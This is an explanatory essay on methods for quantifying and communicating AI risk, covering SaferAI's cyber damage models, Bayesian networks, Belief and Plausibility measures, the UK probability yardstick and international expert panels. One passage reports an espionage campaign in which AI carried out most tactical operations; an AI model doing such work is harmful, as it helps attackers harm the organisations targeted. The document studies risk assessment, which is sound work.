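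The range for the number of groups is less reliable than its percentiles suggest. The analysts assumed that 700 criminal teams work with ransomware suppliers, then multiplied by four shares, such as the share that attack companies of the right size. For the low and high ends they varied three of the shares but kept the 700, though it was also a rough guess. If the true number were 1,400, the high end would be about 80 groups instead of 40. But the range is also wider than it needs to be in one respect, because all three shares are unlikely to be at their lowest or highest together. Readers can find both problems only because the paper shows its calculations.

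In seven of the nine scenarios, the models' damage estimates were higher with the best AI of October 2025 than with no AI. The estimates were higher still, and more uncertain, for an AI that could solve all the test tasks. By December 2026, the October 2025 level was well out of date.

In the ransomware scenario, the human experts' results had such a long upper tail that at least three-quarters of the simulated results were below the mean. The mean is the right figure for calculating average losses, but someone who quoted only the mean would overstate the typical result.

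Experts needed weeks or months for one scenario, so Murray and colleagues had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five imaginary experts for the other eight. On the ransomware scenario, the model's probabilities were on average within 6% of the human experts', but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The humans' estimate of how much AI raises the total risk was sometimes more than ten times the model's. Most of the nine results may therefore be too low.

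In the other two scenarios, AI appeared to reduce the damage. The simulated experts thought that the tools of the time would get in skilled hackers' way, but part of the drop came from the width of their ranges. For quantities with no natural upper limit, the models calculate the mean as

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

Suppose the most likely number of attackers is 10 and the possible values run from 2 to 60, which gives a mean of 17. If an overconfident simulated expert keeps the same most likely value but narrows the range to 5 to 15, the mean falls to 10 and the estimated risk drops by 41%.

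Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and think the models are more useful for comparing risks. They present total risk as charts with ranges, so a hurried reader has no dollar figure to repeat. That reader could still repeat "seven out of nine", but this count weights amateur fraud and sabotage of a power grid equally.

### Expected damage and the damage in a bad year

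The methodology paper says its method will produce claims such as an "X % probability" that yearly damage will exceed some amount. The cyber models instead produce a distribution for the expected damage. If an attack has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year and would cost $100 billion, the expected damage is $1 billion a year. Even if analysts were certain of that figure, the actual damage would be zero in 99 years out of 100 and $100 billion in the other. An insurer that read "$1 billion" as the damage in a bad year would hold far too little money to cover one.

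Murray and colleagues acknowledge that extreme losses probably need a separate model, and that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that losses will exceed a given amount. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* reports such a chance, based on a 2025 survey of cybersecurity experts and forecasters by GovAI, a research organisation. Worms are malicious programs that spread from one computer to another. In a scenario where AI that helps moderately skilled attackers write top-quality exploits is widely available, the median probability of at least one worm attack costing $10 billion or more in 2026 roughly tripled. The median expected damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year.

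"Tripled" is easy to remember but nearly useless without the baseline, since it could mean a rise from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%. The estimate also depends on a condition that a headline writer is likely to leave out.

SaferAI publishes estimates this uncertain mainly because splitting a risk into parts lets critics find the number they dispute. But experts can agree on every part and still reject the total because they disagree with how the model combines the parts. For instance, SaferAI's models keep defences fixed, but real companies would spend more on security if losses rose sharply. More profitable attacks might also attract more criminals. One check would be asking the same experts to estimate the total damage directly and publishing their answer beside the model's. A large gap would mean the experts had considered something the model left out.

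### Bayesian networks for AI risk

SaferAI stores each scenario as a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked quantities in which each quantity's probabilities depend on the quantities that point to it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the University of California, Berkeley, proposes using such networks to develop thresholds for AI cyber risk. Analysts could combine test results with evidence about attackers and update the estimate as they learn more. The paper works through the example of AI-assisted phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money) but does not propose a single definitive threshold.

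Suppose analysts estimate a 30% chance that a new model substantially helps fraudsters. They put the chance of a large wave of fraud at 20% if it does and 5% if it doesn't. They also have a test that comes out positive for 80% of models that substantially help fraudsters and 20% of those that don't.

| | Chance that the model helps fraudsters | Chance of a wave of fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 30% | 9.5% |
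| After a positive result | 63% | 14.5% |
| After a negative result | 10% | 6.5% |

The network shows how much the test should change people's minds, which labs' one-word ratings do not. But it outputs a single probability, and "14.5%" looks more exact than the guesses behind it. If the 20% could be anything from 10% to 50%, the probability after a positive test could be anything from 8% to 33%. Jackson and colleagues want thresholds to be quantitative "even while accounting for uncertainty". A network accounts for uncertainty only if the analysts enter ranges and report the resulting range.

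### Harms that nobody imagined

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their approach can't handle entirely new kinds of AI-enabled attack. *Dark Speculation* criticizes current risk analysis for the same limitation, since a harm that nobody listed receives no probability.

If ten listed scenarios have a combined yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 and analysts have missed an eleventh with a yearly chance of 1 in 200, the real total is six times the reported one.

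The paper proposes that one group write detailed stories of possible catastrophes and that insurance underwriters then estimate the likelihood and cost of each. It recommends keeping the two groups independent, which seems wise because writers might leave out a story if they expected an underwriter to dismiss it. The process should produce a longer list of possible catastrophes, though nobody could know whether it was complete. Decision-makers would then condense the results into summary statistics, and a hurried one could still keep only a single number. A sentence beside that number naming the kinds of harm it excludes would at least stop people from treating it as the total risk.

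### Belief and plausibility

Lohn would supplement probability with two other measures, Belief and Plausibility. Belief is the strength of the evidence that something will happen, and Plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence that it won't. Lohn's example is a die with three hidden faces and three visible ones, of which one has a star and two are blank. The Belief in rolling a star is 1/6, and the Plausibility is 1 − 2/6, or 4/6.

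An expert can express all this with three numbers that add up to 1: the evidence for, the evidence against and the ignorance. For the die they are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Lohn calculates the probability as

probability = evidence for ÷ (evidence for + evidence against)

An expert who answers "25%" when asked about an AI catastrophe could have any of these states of mind.

| Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Belief | Plausibility |
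|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.1% | 99.7% |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 25% | 100% |

The first two rows give a probability of 25%. In the third, the expert uses the language of probability to describe how strong the evidence for a catastrophe is, and knows of no evidence against one.

The formula itself assumes that the missing evidence would divide the same way as the known evidence. An analyst who split the ignorance evenly would get about 42% for the die instead of 33%, and 50% for the second row instead of 25%. The 25% therefore depends almost entirely on a rule for handling ignorance, and someone who received only the percentage wouldn't know that the analyst had chosen a rule.

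The three numbers can also show where two groups disagree. In the study where sceptics and worried experts gave probabilities of 0.1% and 25%, both groups could have had a Belief of 0.05% and disagreed only about the evidence against a catastrophe. The sceptics would have had strong evidence against it (0.4995), and the worried experts almost none (0.0015). Lohn does not claim that they thought this. Their recorded arguments suggest that their Beliefs differed too, but nobody asked them the extra question that would have settled it.

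### When the combination rules disagree

Lohn's brief acknowledges that different ways of combining experts' answers can give very different results. In its example, two experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. An analyst must first decide whether the remaining 85% and 80% are ignorance or evidence against catastrophe, and then choose a rule for combining the answers. Dempster's rule and Yager's rule are for experts with independent evidence. Dempster's discards the conflict between them and scales up what is left, while Yager's counts the conflict as ignorance. Logarithmic pooling, which resembles averaging, is for experts who have interpreted the same evidence differently.

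| Treatment of the remainder | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster's or Yager's | 32% | 100% |
| Evidence against | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Evidence against | Yager's | 3% | 32% |
| Evidence against | Logarithmic pooling | 17% | 17% |

These differences can be smaller. If an analyst treats each expert as only 30% reliable and assigns the rest to ignorance, Dempster's and Yager's rules give Beliefs of 7.8% and 7.6%. But the choice of rule can matter a great deal when experts contradict each other. In a well-known example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, two doctors are each 99% sure of a different diagnosis and give 1% to the same third one. Dempster's rule makes the third diagnosis certain because it is the only one that neither doctor ruled out.

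Lohn also warns that Belief and Plausibility are not always lower and upper bounds on a probability, and that experts have had less practice estimating them than probabilities. Lohn adds that asking for them is still an attempt "to quantify the unknowable", so officials should be as sceptical of the answers as they are of a p(doom).

A hurried reader could do more harm with this format than with a plain probability. A campaigner could accurately quote the second expert above as finding human extinction 99.7% plausible, while an opponent could quote the same expert's Belief of 0.1%. Lohn expects that high Plausibility figures may prompt more aggressive policies, which would be a mistake if officials read them as likelihoods. The safest part of the proposal, which needs no numbers, is that officials who ask about the probability of a catastrophe should also ask how strong the evidence is for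 and against it.

### The British yardstick in cyber assessments

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, already publishes AI assessments that use the British government's probability yardstick, a scale with seven bands.

| Term | Chance |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
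| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% |

The NCSC's 2025 assessment of how AI would affect cyber threats up to 2027 includes these judgements.

| Judgement | Term | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| AI will continue to make parts of cyber intrusions more effective and efficient | Almost certainly | 95–100% |
| Critical systems will become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, if defences lag or stay the same | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
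| Fully automated advanced attacks, from start to finish, will happen before 2027 | Unlikely | 25–35% |

A minister can read these judgements in a minute and learn which outcomes the analysts expect. The second is the easiest to misread, because "a realistic possibility" could mean one chance in ten in ordinary speech but here means nearly an even chance. It also applies only if defences fail to keep up, so a newspaper that left out that condition would present a warning about neglect as a forecast. The assessment displays the scale separately from the judgements, and the experiments on climate and intelligence reports suggest that many readers will not look it up. Printing "40–50%" after the phrase would give those readers the range and add only a few characters.

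The third judgement has a deadline, which makes it easier to check than a risk rating of "low". Jackson and colleagues describe an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical operations. People did the rest, so the campaign was not fully automated, but it was close enough to show why "fully automated" needs a definition. Even a clear case before the deadline would not prove the analysts wrong, since they gave such attacks roughly a 30% chance. To test their estimates, someone would have to take many of the NCSC's "unlikely" judgements and count how many came true.

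The yardstick expresses only likelihood, so "unlikely" could rest on excellent evidence or very little. The gaps between its bands discourage arguments over a percentage point, but an analyst who thinks the probability is 22% or 52% has no exact term for it. Like the US scale, it suits ordinary cyber threats but is too coarse for setting limits on catastrophic risk.

### International expert panels on AI

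The *International AI Safety Report*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, is the closest AI equivalent to the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Around 100 experts contribute, and some thirty countries nominate people to its advisory panel. The first full edition, in January 2025, did not tie its likelihood words to numerical ranges. It reported that some experts thought it implausible that humans would lose control of AI within several years, some thought it likely, and others saw a modest likelihood that deserved attention because the harm would be so severe.

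That sentence describes the disagreement honestly, and nobody can turn it into a false consensus figure. But it omits how many experts held each view and what "modest" meant, so it would fit a panel split 90 to 5 to 5 as well as one split evenly in three. A reader in a hurry will reduce it to "experts disagree", which can justify almost any policy. The second edition, published in February 2026, described three paths for progress up to 2030 as plausible: slowing down, continuing at the current pace or accelerating dramatically. It did not give the chance of each, so a government could prepare for all three but could not use the report to decide how to divide its budget between them.

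The panel could keep its prose and add a small anonymous survey asking its contributors how likely a defined event is by a set date. The report would then give the range covering the middle half of the answers. The 2022 forecasting tournament produced figures of this kind. The survey would still measure opinion, not evidence, and journalists would probably quote the median, so the report would have to give the reasons for the high and low answers beside the figures.

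The United Nations General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and must summarise existing research each year without prescribing policy. The founding resolution does not require a scale for likelihood or confidence, or a particular way of recording dissent. The panel can therefore use the climate panel's scales, parts of which confused the climate panel's own authors, or adopt a simpler one.

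### No tests on directors or regulators

Nobody seems to have published a test of any of these formats on company directors or AI regulators. SaferAI studied how experts produce estimates, not how officials read them, and Lohn's brief contains no experiment.

A direct test would not be expensive. Researchers could give a few hundred directors the same evidence about an imaginary model, presented as a distribution, as Belief and Plausibility, as a word with a range, or as a panel's summary. They could ask each director whether to release the model and, a week later, what the director remembered about the risk. If most could recall only one number, researchers would still learn which number directors remembered from each format.
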